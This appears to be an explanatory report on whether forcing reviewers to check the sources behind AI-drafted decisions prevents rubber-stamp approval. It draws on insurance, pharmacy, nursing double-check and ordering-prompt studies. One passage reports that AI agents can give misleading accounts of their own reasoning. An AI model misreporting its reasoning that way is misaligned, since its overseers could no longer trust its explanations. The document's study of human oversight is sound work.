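# Does forced provenance review prevent rubber stamping in high-volume human sign-off?

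## What is rubber stamping, and what would forced provenance review require?

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) have a system draft decisions that a person must approve before they take effect. The recorded approval is called a sign-off. Doctors sign off clinical notes drafted by software, insurers' staff sign off claim decisions, and people who use AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps, such as finding a file and sending it) approve the agent's actions as it goes. These checks work only if the person examines what they approve. Rubber stamping means approving items without examining them enough to notice an error, and a long queue makes this more likely.

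One proposed remedy is forced provenance review, in which the software blocks approval until the reviewer has gone through the inputs and stated reasoning behind an output and attested to doing so. Provenance is the record of where an output came from: its source data, the steps applied to them and the system that applied them.

Suppose an insurer's AI drafts a decision on every home insurance claim, with a sentence or two of reasons, and a clerk either approves the draft or sends it back. One draft denies a claim for a burst pipe because the policy lapsed on 1 March, eight days before the pipe burst. The policy schedule, however, gives the lapse date as 1 May. The draft is wrong, and nothing in its wording gives that away. The clerk has to open the schedule. (To refuse a draft, in what follows, means to send it back, whether the draft would pay the claim or deny it.)

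In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a real queue of this kind at the American health insurer Cigna, using the company's internal records. An algorithm flagged mismatches between diagnoses and tests, and company doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. Over two months of 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Cigna disputed the account, calling it "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Maryland's insurance regulator replied that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software" would struggle to comply with state law. The time saved explains the temptation. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time, while at five minutes each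 they would take 25,000 hours.

People also approve wrong drafts after looking at them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The radiologists had the evidence in front of them, and their task was to read it. A rule that gets the clerk to open the policy schedule therefore addresses rubber stamping but may not reduce automation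 bias.

Regulators have noticed both problems, but their rules mostly don't specify a procedure. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), goes further. It requires human involvement to be active and "not just a token gesture", and reviewers must take into account the data behind the decision. This applies to every decision about a person, because spot checks leave some decisions with no human involvement. Covering every decision pushes organisations towards item-by-item sign-off, which creates the long queues.

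### Four requirements that pass for one another

The case for forced provenance review rests on a distinction between review and verification drawn by Manuel Rochia, a former compliance officer. In *Don't Trust. Verify*, Rochia (2026) argues that review means judging whether an output is acceptable, while verification means examining the inputs, assumptions and alternatives behind it. Rules for human oversight usually require review, and under time pressure reviewers check only whether the answer looks plausible.

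A rule that demands verification can still mean very different things on the clerk's screen:

1. *Available provenance.* The policy schedule sits in the claim file and the clerk may open it. An access log can prove that the clerk opened it, or never did.
2. *Displayed provenance.* The software puts the schedule beside the draft. The record proves what was on the screen and for how long. It cannot prove that anyone read it.
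3. *Click confirmation.* The clerk must tick a box stating "I have reviewed the sources and reasoning". The record proves that someone ticked the box at a certain time.
4. *Active re-entry.* The clerk must type in the lapse date from the schedule, or reconstruct some other fact from the record. A correct entry proves that the clerk had that fact in hand.

Organisations can meet the first requirement without any reviewer using the records they store. The assessment scale in *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) accounts for this by giving a piece of work the top mark for traceability only when an independent reviewer has used the records to reconstruct the result.

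Click confirmation adds a name to the decision, and perhaps some sense of responsibility, but it cannot show that the clerk checked the file. A tick 1.2 seconds after the file opens shows that the clerk did not read it, but a clerk who takes two minutes may have been reading carefully or doing something else.

Active re-entry proves more, provided the designer picks the right fact. If the AI's draft already contains "1 March", the clerk can copy the date without seeing the schedule. If the draft hides the date, the clerk has to find it, and the software can compare the two values and flag a mismatch even if the clerk hasn't noticed it. But typing the lapse date doesn't show that the clerk read the exclusions on page nine. A hospital trial has directly tested whether re-entry outperforms a click in practice, and a later section covers it.

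The closest legislation to forced provenance review is the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to mandatory human reviews of insurance claim denials* (2026). Before an insurer denied or reduced a claim that AI had assisted with, the bill would have required a qualified person to analyse the facts and the policy terms independently of the AI, and to review the accuracy of its output. The insurer would have had to record that person's name, the time of the decision and the basis for it. This is stricter than a tick box, but the bill sets no test of whether the independent analysis took place, and an insurer could fill in the record from the AI's own draft. It also covers only denials and reductions, so a clerk could have approved mistaken payments without this review. The bill passed the House on 5 March 2026 and died in the Senate's Rules committee eight days later, according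 to FastDemocracy's page on *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*.

### Attesting to inputs and attesting to reasoning

An attestation is a reviewer's signed or recorded statement that a check was done. (Computer scientists use the word for a cryptographic proof of which software ran. That kind of attestation gives an audit trail but cannot ensure good human oversight, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) acknowledges.) Forced provenance review requires the clerk to attest to two different kinds of thing at once.

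A clerk who attests that the inputs are right can compare them with a source. If the schedule gives 1 May and the draft gives 1 March, two clerks who look will agree that the dates don't match. An auditor can repeat the comparison a year later to check whether the attestation was true. But the comparison misses whatever the draft left out. If the claim file also holds a letter reinstating the policy, every fact in the draft may match its source and the decision may still be wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes the same point about AI summaries, which can reverse the meaning of a document using only statements found in it.

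Reasoning has no such source. Suppose the dates are right and the draft denies the claim because the policy excludes floods. The clerk has to judge whether a burst pipe counts as a flood, and a well-written paragraph from the AI will push the clerk towards one answer. Agents can also give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reasoning that does not match what drove their actions, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Rochia concedes that most AI outputs do not expose their assumptions. So a clerk who attests to the reasoning is vouching for a text that the AI produced about its decision. A single tick box for "inputs and reasoning" therefore mixes a factual statement that an auditor can test with an opinion that the auditor can only agree or disagree with.

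### Measuring a reviewer

Four quantities describe how well sign-off works. Prevalence, $p$, is the share of items in the queue that are wrong. The error-catch rate, $E$, is the share of wrong items that the reviewer refuses or corrects. The false-refusal rate, $F$, is the share of correct items that the reviewer refuses. The fourth is time per item.

Organisations more often report how frequently the reviewer agreed with the AI, or turned out to be right overall. Both figures mislead when errors are rare. Take 1,000 drafts, ten of them wrong, and three imaginary clerks:

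| | Approves everything | Checks, with some mistakes | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts caught | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Good drafts refused | 0 of 990 | 50 of 990 | 990 of 990 |
| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 94.2% | 0% |
| Right overall | 99.0% | 94.8% | 1.0% |

The clerk who approves everything is right 99% of the time but catches nothing. The clerk who does the job looks worse on both percentages, and a manager is likely to hear about the 50 mistakes among that clerk's 58 refusals.

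The override rate, the share of drafts that the reviewer refuses or changes, has a related defect: it equals $pE + (1-p)F$, so it depends on three unknowns. An override rate of 1% could come from a good AI with a perfect reviewer ($p$ = 1%, $E$ = 100%, $F$ = 0) or a bad AI with a barely attentive one ($p$ = 20%, $E$ = 5%, $F$ = 0). Figures from clinical practice suggest that this ambiguity matters. *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in notes drafted by AI scribes (software that writes up medical consultations), cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The vendor had an interest in showing a large gap, and some of the automated reviewer's extra findings may be false alarms, but a low override rate is still weak evidence that the drafts contain few errors.

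Complaints do not make up for this gap either. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal denials from its system. One person who did, a physician billed $350 for a vitamin D test, lost an internal appeal. An outside doctor later found the test justified, seven months after the blood draw.

To estimate $E$ separately, an organisation needs either a second, independent review of a sample of approved items or seeded errors, which are known mistakes it plants in the queue. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also recommends seeding to keep reviewers in practice. Planted mistakes have to resemble natural ones, or the measured catch rate will overstate how well the reviewer catches natural mistakes. In a test reported in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that could look up only one line of a draft picked the planted error 32% of the time, compared with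 15% for a random pick. The reviewer may have been good at choosing suspicious lines, or the planted errors may have stood out.

A high catch rate also means little on its own, since anyone can catch errors by refusing a great deal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, gives the case of an overseer that catches 99% of wrong recommendations but also refuses 58% of correct ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses signal detection theory, a standard tool from psychology, to separate a reviewer's skill from their tendency to refuse. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity, $d' = z(E) - z(F)$, measures how well the reviewer tells wrong items from right ones. The criterion, $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(E) + z(F)]$, measures how much evidence the reviewer wants before refusing. A useful remedy raises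 $d'$, whereas one that only makes clerks nervous lowers $c$, so they refuse more good drafts along with more bad ones.

### Two predictions

Supporters of forced provenance review expect $E$ to rise, because a clerk who has to open the schedule will see the date. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, similarly holds that human oversight gains safety value "through a defined procedure". Its procedure includes establishing the answer independently and recomputing quantities from the inputs. Sceptics expect the same errors plus delay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that approval of each decision "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput", and sceptics think clerks will click through the forced steps too as they get used to them.

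Searches of PubMed and a large preprint archive for work since 2025 found no trial of the complete procedure. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), reviewers carried out one half of it by opening the source of every finding before they accepted, edited or rejected it. The study used this step to grade the agent's drafts, and its results do not show what the same reviewers would have missed without it.

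The closest experiment showed people provenance but did not force them to review it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each approve or deny 12 actions proposed by an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. One group of 20 saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. Another group saw the user's original restriction, the history of the file involved and what the action would do combined with earlier steps. The volunteers with the conventional prompt caught 45% of the unsafe actions and refused 8% of the legitimate ones, taking a median of 16.3 seconds. Those with the fuller screen caught 76% and refused 14%, taking a median of 33.2 seconds. On those pooled rates, $d'$ rises from about 1.3 to 1.8 and $c$ falls from about 0.75 to 0.19, so the volunteers with the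 fuller screen were better at telling unsafe actions from legitimate ones and also refused more readily.

At the same rates, the clerk reviewing the insurer's 1,000 drafts with ten errors would catch about three more errors, send back 58 more good drafts and work nearly five more hours. The clerk's rates would probably differ, since half the volunteers' items were bad and almost none of the clerk's are. A better display also does not always improve accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a clearer interface for checking an agent's work helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

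Evidence on the effects of making the review mandatory has to come from places that require one part of the procedure at a time. Hospitals have done this the longest, by requiring a second person to verify a drug before a patient receives it.

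## What happens when pharmacists and nurses must verify before a drug is given?

In a hospital, a doctor prescribes a medicine, a pharmacist dispenses it, and a nurse prepares and gives the dose. Each of them has something to check the drug against, whether a reference work that lists its dangers, a photograph of what the tablets should look like, or the patient's chart. Researchers have planted errors at each of these stages, or watched for ones that occurred naturally, and counted how many were missed by people who had the evidence available.

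### Prescribers who can look a drug up

Prescribers can usually look up the evidence but don't have to. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) tested this arrangement with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. The students prescribed for simulated patients from lists of three or eight medicines. One medicine on each list would have endangered the patient, and the students were told to prescribe all but those they believed to be errors. They could open a standard drug reference in the prescribing software at any time, and the software logged which pages they opened and for how long.

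Each student worked through some scenarios with correct safety alerts, some with incorrect alerts and some with none. The incorrect alerts flagged a harmless medicine instead of the dangerous one. The researchers had warned the students that alerts could be wrong and told them to trust the reference if an alert conflicted with it.

Alerts made the students check less. When students used the reference at all, they spent 34% of their working time in it without alerts, 27% with incorrect alerts and 18% with correct ones. Fewer students opened the page on the dangerous medicine when the alerts were incorrect than when there were none. Those who opened that page made fewer errors. This was true of both short and long lists with incorrect alerts, but without alerts the difference was statistically significant only for the long lists.

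Even after opening the page that revealed the error, 35% of students without alerts and 46% of those with incorrect alerts missed it. Students also had trouble dismissing false alarms, and 45.9% refused the harmless medicine even after opening the page that contradicted the alert.

Researchers call it "looking but not seeing" when someone looks at information but doesn't take it in because their attention is elsewhere. In the insurance example, the clerk opens the policy schedule, scrolls past "1 May" and approves the denial. One explanation is that people with an automated aid put less effort into processing what they look up. Lyell and colleagues found some support for this in an earlier analysis of the same experiment, in which students who missed errors experienced a lower mental load than those who caught them. But automation can't be the whole explanation, since over a third of students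 missed the error with no alerts. The task also required them to connect a warning in the reference with a detail in the patient's history, and a student can read both without making the connection.

Students who missed the dangerous medicine spent 24.7% of their time in the reference, compared with 28.4% for those who caught it. The difference is statistically significant, but it is so small that a minimum reading time could hardly have separated the two groups.

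The link between opening the page and catching the error is also only a correlation. The experiment controlled which alerts students saw, so it can show that alerts reduce checking, but the students decided which pages to open. Careful students may have opened more pages and also read them better, and others may have opened a page because they already suspected the drug. Lyell and colleagues consider it "very likely" that reduced checking caused errors, and some causal effect is plausible, because a student who doesn't know about a danger has to learn of it somewhere.

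That effect may be smaller under a rule that forces people to open the evidence, because the rule acts on those who would otherwise have left it closed, and they may read it less attentively than those who chose to open it. Even if they read it just as well, they would still miss at least a third of the errors when they got no alert and nearly half when the alert was incorrect. Earlier attempts to reduce automation bias had mostly failed, according to the paper, including some that prompted people to verify.

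### The pharmacist's product check

Before a bottle of tablets leaves a pharmacy, a pharmacist must confirm that it holds the right drug. The pharmacist checks the tablets, or a photograph of them, against the prescription and a reference photograph of the prescribed drug. After comparing the colour, shape, score line and stamped code, the pharmacist accepts or rejects the bottle. This check has two advantages over consulting a drug reference. The evidence is already on the screen, and the pharmacist only has to decide whether two pictures show the same tablet.

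Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, had 30 American pharmacists each carry out 200 of these checks online, 100 with an AI's help and 100 without. About a quarter of the bottles held the wrong drug. For half the pharmacists, the AI showed ticks or crosses for the four features of the tablet. The other half also saw a chart of how confident the AI was. The AI normally identifies 98.46% of tablets correctly, which would have produced too few mistakes to study, so the researchers chose images that lowered its accuracy to 79%. (Its advice was right slightly more often, in 82 of 100 cases, because in three it misidentified a wrong drug but still recommended rejecting it.)

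Without AI, the pharmacists caught 81.2% of the wrong drugs and refused 5.4% of the right ones. Nearly one wrong bottle in five therefore got past a trained professional who had both pictures on the screen and nothing else to do. With AI, the results depended on whether its advice was good:

| | AI verdict only | AI verdict with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drugs caught when the AI advised rejecting | 91.8% | 96.1% |
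| Wrong drugs caught when the AI advised accepting | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drugs refused when the AI advised accepting | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Right drugs refused when the AI advised rejecting | 18.8% | 13.8% |

The second row matters most for sign-off because it covers the cases in which the AI was wrong and only the pharmacist could stop the error. Lester and colleagues conclude from it that showing uncertainty protects against bad advice to approve a misfilled bottle. But each group had only 15 pharmacists, who each saw two such bottles, and the percentages correspond exactly to 25 and 23 of the 30 decisions per group, a difference of two. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 14 percentage points in favour of the plain verdict to 27 points in favour of showing uncertainty. That range does not account for decisions by the same person being related. Both groups also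 saw the same two bottles, so the result may reflect those bottles more than AI mistakes in general. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether showing uncertainty helps people catch an AI's wrong approvals.

The other rows are based on far more decisions. Pooled by group, they show that pharmacists caught 81% of errors without AI, 91% with the plain verdict and 95% with uncertainty shown. They wrongly refused 5.4%, 4.6% and 7.6% of correct bottles, respectively. In signal detection terms, sensitivity ($d'$) is about 2.5 without AI, 3.0 with the plain verdict and 3.1 with uncertainty, while the criterion ($c$) falls from 0.36 to 0.19 to −0.11. The AI made pharmacists better at telling right bottles from wrong ones, but the uncertainty chart added little to that and mainly made them more willing to refuse. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the chart introduced doubt. The comparison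 with unaided work is less certain because the pharmacists checked different images without AI.

Pharmacists' average time to check a bottle ranged from about five to nine seconds, and was longest when the AI wrongly told them to reject a good one.

The researchers also used the pharmacists' webcams to record where they looked. According to *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (2025), between 19% and 26% of their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) were on the AI's display when it was present. Without AI, they looked first at the reference photograph in 74% of trials. With AI, they looked first at its ticks and crosses in about 42% of trials, so in those trials they saw a verdict before the evidence. The group with the uncertainty chart looked at it last before deciding in half the trials.

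Pharmacists still looked at the tablets, with a median of four fixations on the filled bottle with or without AI. Their median time on the bottle was 0.80 seconds both with the plain verdict and with no AI. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that overreliance may explain why they spent less time on the bottle with the plain verdict than with the uncertainty chart.

Pharmacists looked at the bottle for a median of 1.30 seconds when the AI's advice was unhelpful, compared with 0.81 seconds when it was helpful. They may have noticed a conflict and gone back to the evidence. But 16 of every 18 pieces of unhelpful advice were false alarms about good bottles, so the increase mainly shows that pharmacists re-examined bottles when the AI rejected them. It shows very little about what they did when the AI wrongly approved one.

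### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug at the bedside before the first nurse may give it. After the first nurse prepares the dose, the second verifies the prescription, the dose for the patient's weight, the time of the last dose, the drug and any liquid used to dilute it, the calculation, the amount prepared and the patient's identity.

The check can take two forms, and the difference matters for AI sign-off. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the original source without knowing the first nurse's result. In a primed check, the second nurse already knows it. Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and the prescription is for 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram. The right dose is 180 mg, or 7.5 ml of a syrup that contains 24 mg per millilitre. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg and draws up 13 ml. A second nurse who calculates the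 dose from the chart will get 7.5 ml and notice the mismatch, but one who is asked "13 ml of paracetamol, can you check it?" can look at the syringe, see 13 ml and agree.

A clerk who reads an AI's draft decision before the claim file is doing a primed check, because the clerk will look for confirmation of the answer already on the screen. Forced provenance review does not change this unless it also hides the draft.

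Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should stop making double checks mandatory, based partly on a study by Westbrook's team at a Sydney children's hospital. Observers shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared what the nurses gave with the patients' charts. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and explained in detail how to do one. Nurses carried out an independent check for 36 of them (1.0%) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%). The remaining 231 doses (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none.

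The mandatory checks had no detectable benefit. Errors occurred in 72 of every 100 double-checked doses and 71 of every 100 others. These rates are high partly because the team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21, where 1 means no difference). That interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and some harm, so the study did not prove that primed checks are useless. The comparison group was also small and unusual, because it consisted of doses for which nurses had broken the rule.

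For another 1,577 doses, the policy left the choice to the nurse, who asked for a double check 416 times. Doses with these voluntary checks had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for doses without one (odds ratio 0.71, from 0.54 to 0.95). Most of the difference came from errors in the dose. Checks may work when professionals choose them but not when a rule requires them. A nurse who asks for a second opinion probably has a specific doubt, and the colleague may take the request more seriously than the twentieth routine one of the shift.

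However, selection could produce the same result. Nurses were more likely to ask for a voluntary check when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse with time to find a colleague also has time to measure carefully. The analysis adjusted for multitasking and a dozen other factors, but it could not adjust for how careful a nurse was being that day. On the other hand, less experienced nurses asked for more voluntary checks, and if they did so for the doses they found hardest, the checks may have prevented more errors than estimated.

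Two other details make it hard to draw a firm contrast between voluntary and mandatory checks. Only seven of the 416 voluntary checks were independent, so independence cannot explain why voluntary checks were associated with fewer errors. The odds ratio for voluntary checks, 0.71, is also well within the range of plausible values for mandatory checks, so the two results may reflect the same modest effect, measured with a lot of noise.

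The time that double checking takes is easier to establish. At the Sydney hospital, each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. This came to about 133 hours of nursing a day across the hospital. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which double checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines given. At 6.4 minutes per check, preventing one error would take roughly 124 hours of a second nurse's time. This estimate is crude because it combines data from two hospitals that counted errors very differently, but it helps explain why the value of double checking is disputed. A hospital might readily spend that much time to prevent a fatal overdose, but would be less willing to spend it to prevent a late signature.

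### When the second check is independent

American hospitals adopted double checking in the 1960s, Westbrook writes, applying the engineering principle of redundancy, which means backing up one component with a second. Redundancy greatly reduces failures when the two components fail independently. If each nurse misses a third of errors, two nurses working independently should both miss only a ninth, but if the second nurse repeats the first nurse's mistakes, the pair will still miss a third.

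Until recently, the evidence could not show whether truly independent checks deliver this benefit. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of which reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), one of the better experiments, compared pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses in a simulation. Seven of the 21 pairs who had to double-check detected planted errors, against two of the 22 pairs who had to single-check. Double-checking improved detection, but two thirds of the pairs who did it still failed. In some of those pairs, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second falsely reassured them.

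Westbrook's group then ran a randomised trial that required paired nurses to check independently. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave simulated medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of errors, while pairs caught 77.7%. Pairs took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

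The gain is well short of what two fully independent checkers should achieve. If each caught 66.3% of errors, together they should catch about 89%. Part of the shortfall may arise because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Another part comes from social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when someone else shares the task. To measure it, the researchers compared how each nurse performed alone and as the first checker in a pair. Westbrook puts the drop at about 10% overall.

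The effect of checking in pairs also differed sharply by experience. Experienced nurses caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs, close to the 86% expected if the two checks were fully independent. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference small enough to be chance.

The same thing could happen with AI, because a reviewer who believes the system has already checked a claim, or that an auditor will look at it later, has a reason to relax. Hospitals can't remove that belief by keeping the two checkers apart. The nurses in this trial worked separately, and some still relaxed. The trial also tested independent checks under favourable conditions, and nurses told the researchers they could not do them on a busy ward.

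All these nursing figures cover errors that got through or that nurses caught. They do not include the share of correct doses that a second nurse challenged, so the only known drawback of a double check is the time it takes.

### Why required checks turn into primed ones

The Sydney nurses completed some kind of double check for over 93% of the doses that required one, but the checks were almost never independent, which is what makes them useful. This happened even though Sydney's policy was explicit. Elsewhere, unclear instructions explain some cases of the same problem. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, obtained usable policies from 82 English hospital trusts. Of these, 63% required the check to be independent, but only 26% gave any further detail on how to do it or why independence matters.

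*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) gives a better explanation, based on 230 hours of observation in three English children's wards. Hospital rules there required two nurses to sign for most medicines. Nurses had too little time and too few colleagues to do two full checks, so they developed the primed check to get the second signature. The researchers call it "performative at best". Some nurses also thought the check was pointless when they knew both the drug and the child. "It was right on Wednesday, it's still right today," one said about a dose that had not changed for three shifts.

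That nurse's reasoning is sound for most doses but fails for the rare one that somebody has altered or miscalculated since Wednesday. After a long run of correct items, people learn to think checking is unnecessary, and they are almost always right. Nurses on the same wards also found ways around the barcode scanners.

Signatures are therefore a poor way to judge attempts at improvement. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies, four of which tested ways to get nurses to comply more often. In an American rehabilitation unit, the second nurse had to sign a small sticker for each insulin dose, and the share of doses with a documented double check rose from 35% to 72% in about four weeks. The unit counted signatures, so some of the rise may reflect better paperwork rather than more checking. A Chinese hospital reported 100% compliance based on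 inspections and its own nursing records.

By contrast, covert observers in a Malaysian intensive care unit for newborns found that the share of doses for which a second nurse checked the calculation fell from 79.3% to 4.7% after a programme of lectures, posters and a new standard procedure. The study attributed the fall mainly to a shortage of available colleagues and nurses' reluctance to interrupt those who were busy, problems that training cannot solve.

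An American children's hospital had more convincing success with a rule that staff verify the programming of infusion pumps before scans under anaesthetic. Two-person verification rose from zero to 90% of cases and stayed there, and the second check caught four programming errors before they could reach a child. The hospital had built the check into a pause that the team already took before each procedure, when a second person was present and had stopped other work. It reached this result after 24 rounds of testing and revision.

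Nurses also tend to skip the step that most needs independent thought. In a British children's hospital described by Zhao and colleagues, they followed the policy at least 90% of the time for 11 of 15 steps, but independently checked the dose calculation in fewer than a third of cases. Redoing a calculation takes more effort than looking at a label. A reviewer who must check both the inputs and the reasoning of an AI's output could likewise confirm the names and dates but accept the argument without checking it.

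Pairs of nurses can also check a step without noticing that it is wrong. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* records 29 errors that nurses could still have intercepted at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the pair had checked the incorrect step and not recognised the mistake. Better compliance would not have prevented those 14 errors, because the nurses had already followed the rule.

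Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs and followed 4,417 children over 40 months. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase. If nurses there had been checking in the same way as those in Sydney, the unit lost little protection by ending the requirement. Its results would then not show whether independent checks are valuable, because it may never have had them. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year British research programme that will test a safer single check against the present system, including in a trial that compares groups of wards or hospitals.

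Defenders of double checking mostly want fewer and better checks. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists studies in which a second check caught anything from 15% to 95% of errors. One of them, a 2010 simulation, suggests a reason for part of that range. Second nurses used a checklist to look for medicines intended for the wrong patient. They caught 15% of these errors when the checklist did not prompt them to verify the patient's identifiers, and 80% when it did. Both groups had to check, but only the second was told to compare a particular fact with its source, which active re-entry would make compulsory.

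## Is re-entering or justifying better than clicking to confirm?

Doctors who order drugs, scans and tests on a computer sometimes place an order in the wrong patient's record. Software designers have tried to prevent this by making doctors either click to confirm or type in a fact. Forced provenance review could use either step, and a large randomised trial has compared them.

Most wrong-patient orders are slips. Suppose a doctor is reading Mr Allen's record when a nurse phones about Mrs Brown. The doctor opens Mrs Brown's record to answer, goes back to thinking about Mr Allen, and orders his antibiotic with her record still on the screen. The doctor knows who needs the antibiotic and would see the mistake by glancing at the name on the screen. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, report that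 researchers phoned clinicians soon after they had placed wrong-patient orders and traced 80.6% of the errors to interruptions. Only 10.6% came from clicking on a neighbouring name in a list.

### One click or three facts

In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013), Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues examined 901,776 ordering sessions by 4,028 clinicians between December 2010 and June 2011. They randomly assigned each clinician to one of three versions of the ordering software, described in Columbia University's *Our Impact*. The first had no prompt. The second showed the patient's name, sex and age when the clinician opened the order screen, and required one click to confirm them. The third blocked the order screen until the clinician typed the patient's initials, sex and age.

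| | No prompt | One click | Re-entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a wrong-patient event, compared with no prompt | 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 95% confidence interval | | 0.72 to 0.98 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| Wrong-patient orders per 100,000 | 58 | about 49 | about 35 |

The bottom row applies the trial's odds ratios to the rate of 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 that Adelman's group measured before the trial. At that rate, a click would prevent about nine such errors per 100,000 orders and re-entry about 23. The two confidence intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Dividing the odds ratio for re-entry by the one for clicking gives 0.71, so clinicians who re-entered information had about 29% fewer wrong-patient events than those who clicked.

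Clicking to confirm left about five in six of the errors in place, while re-entry left three in five. The click did have some effect, which suggests that people don't ignore every confirmation box.

### What the trial counted

The researchers couldn't check millions of orders by hand, so they had a computer search for a pattern called retract-and-reorder, in which a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within ten minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next ten. To test the method, they investigated 223 of these events and confirmed that 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. They then used the method to estimate that clinicians in four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University contrasts this with an earlier estimate, based on voluntary reporting, of about nine a year for an average hospital.

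Almost a quarter of the events were therefore false alarms. A doctor might cancel a duplicate order and then order the same test for the next patient. Neither prompt should have much effect on such coincidences, so the false alarms probably made both prompts look less effective than they were. If re-entry did not change the number of false alarms and cut real errors to a fraction $r$ of their former number, then $0.60 = 0.238 + 0.762r$, and $r$ is about 0.48. The same calculation for the click prompt gives 0.79.

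The measure also records only errors that the clinician noticed and reversed, which could have made the prompts look better than they were. If clinicians place $W$ wrong orders and notice a share $s$ of them in time, the computer counts $sW$. A prompt can lower this count by reducing $W$, but also by reducing $s$. A clinician who has just typed in a patient's initials may feel sure they have the right record and be less likely to look again.

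*Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors* gives some idea of how many errors the measure misses. In it, Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues (2023) searched 293,039 orders for imaging that involved radiation. They found 148 wrong-patient orders that clinicians had reversed and three that had led to a patient receiving radiation by mistake. If clinicians notice 98% of their wrong orders, false reassurance could explain a 40% fall only if about 20 times as many errors went unnoticed as before, and staff would probably have seen the consequences.

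The 98% is probably too high, though. The count of three errors that reached patients came from a New York incident reporting system, and hospitals may not have reported every case. An error that a radiographer queried before the scan might appear in neither count. Re-entry probably did prevent a substantial share of wrong orders, but the trial did not measure this directly.

Its published figures also do not include anything like a false-refusal rate, which would show how many correct orders clinicians delayed or dropped because of a prompt.

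### Would re-entry work as well on an AI's draft?

Re-entry would serve different purposes for the doctor in the trial and the clerk at the insurer. The doctor already has the right patient in mind, so a prompt for the patient's initials makes the doctor compare that patient with the open record, and a mismatch becomes obvious. The clerk doesn't know when the policy lapsed and would have to find the date in the policy schedule before typing it in.

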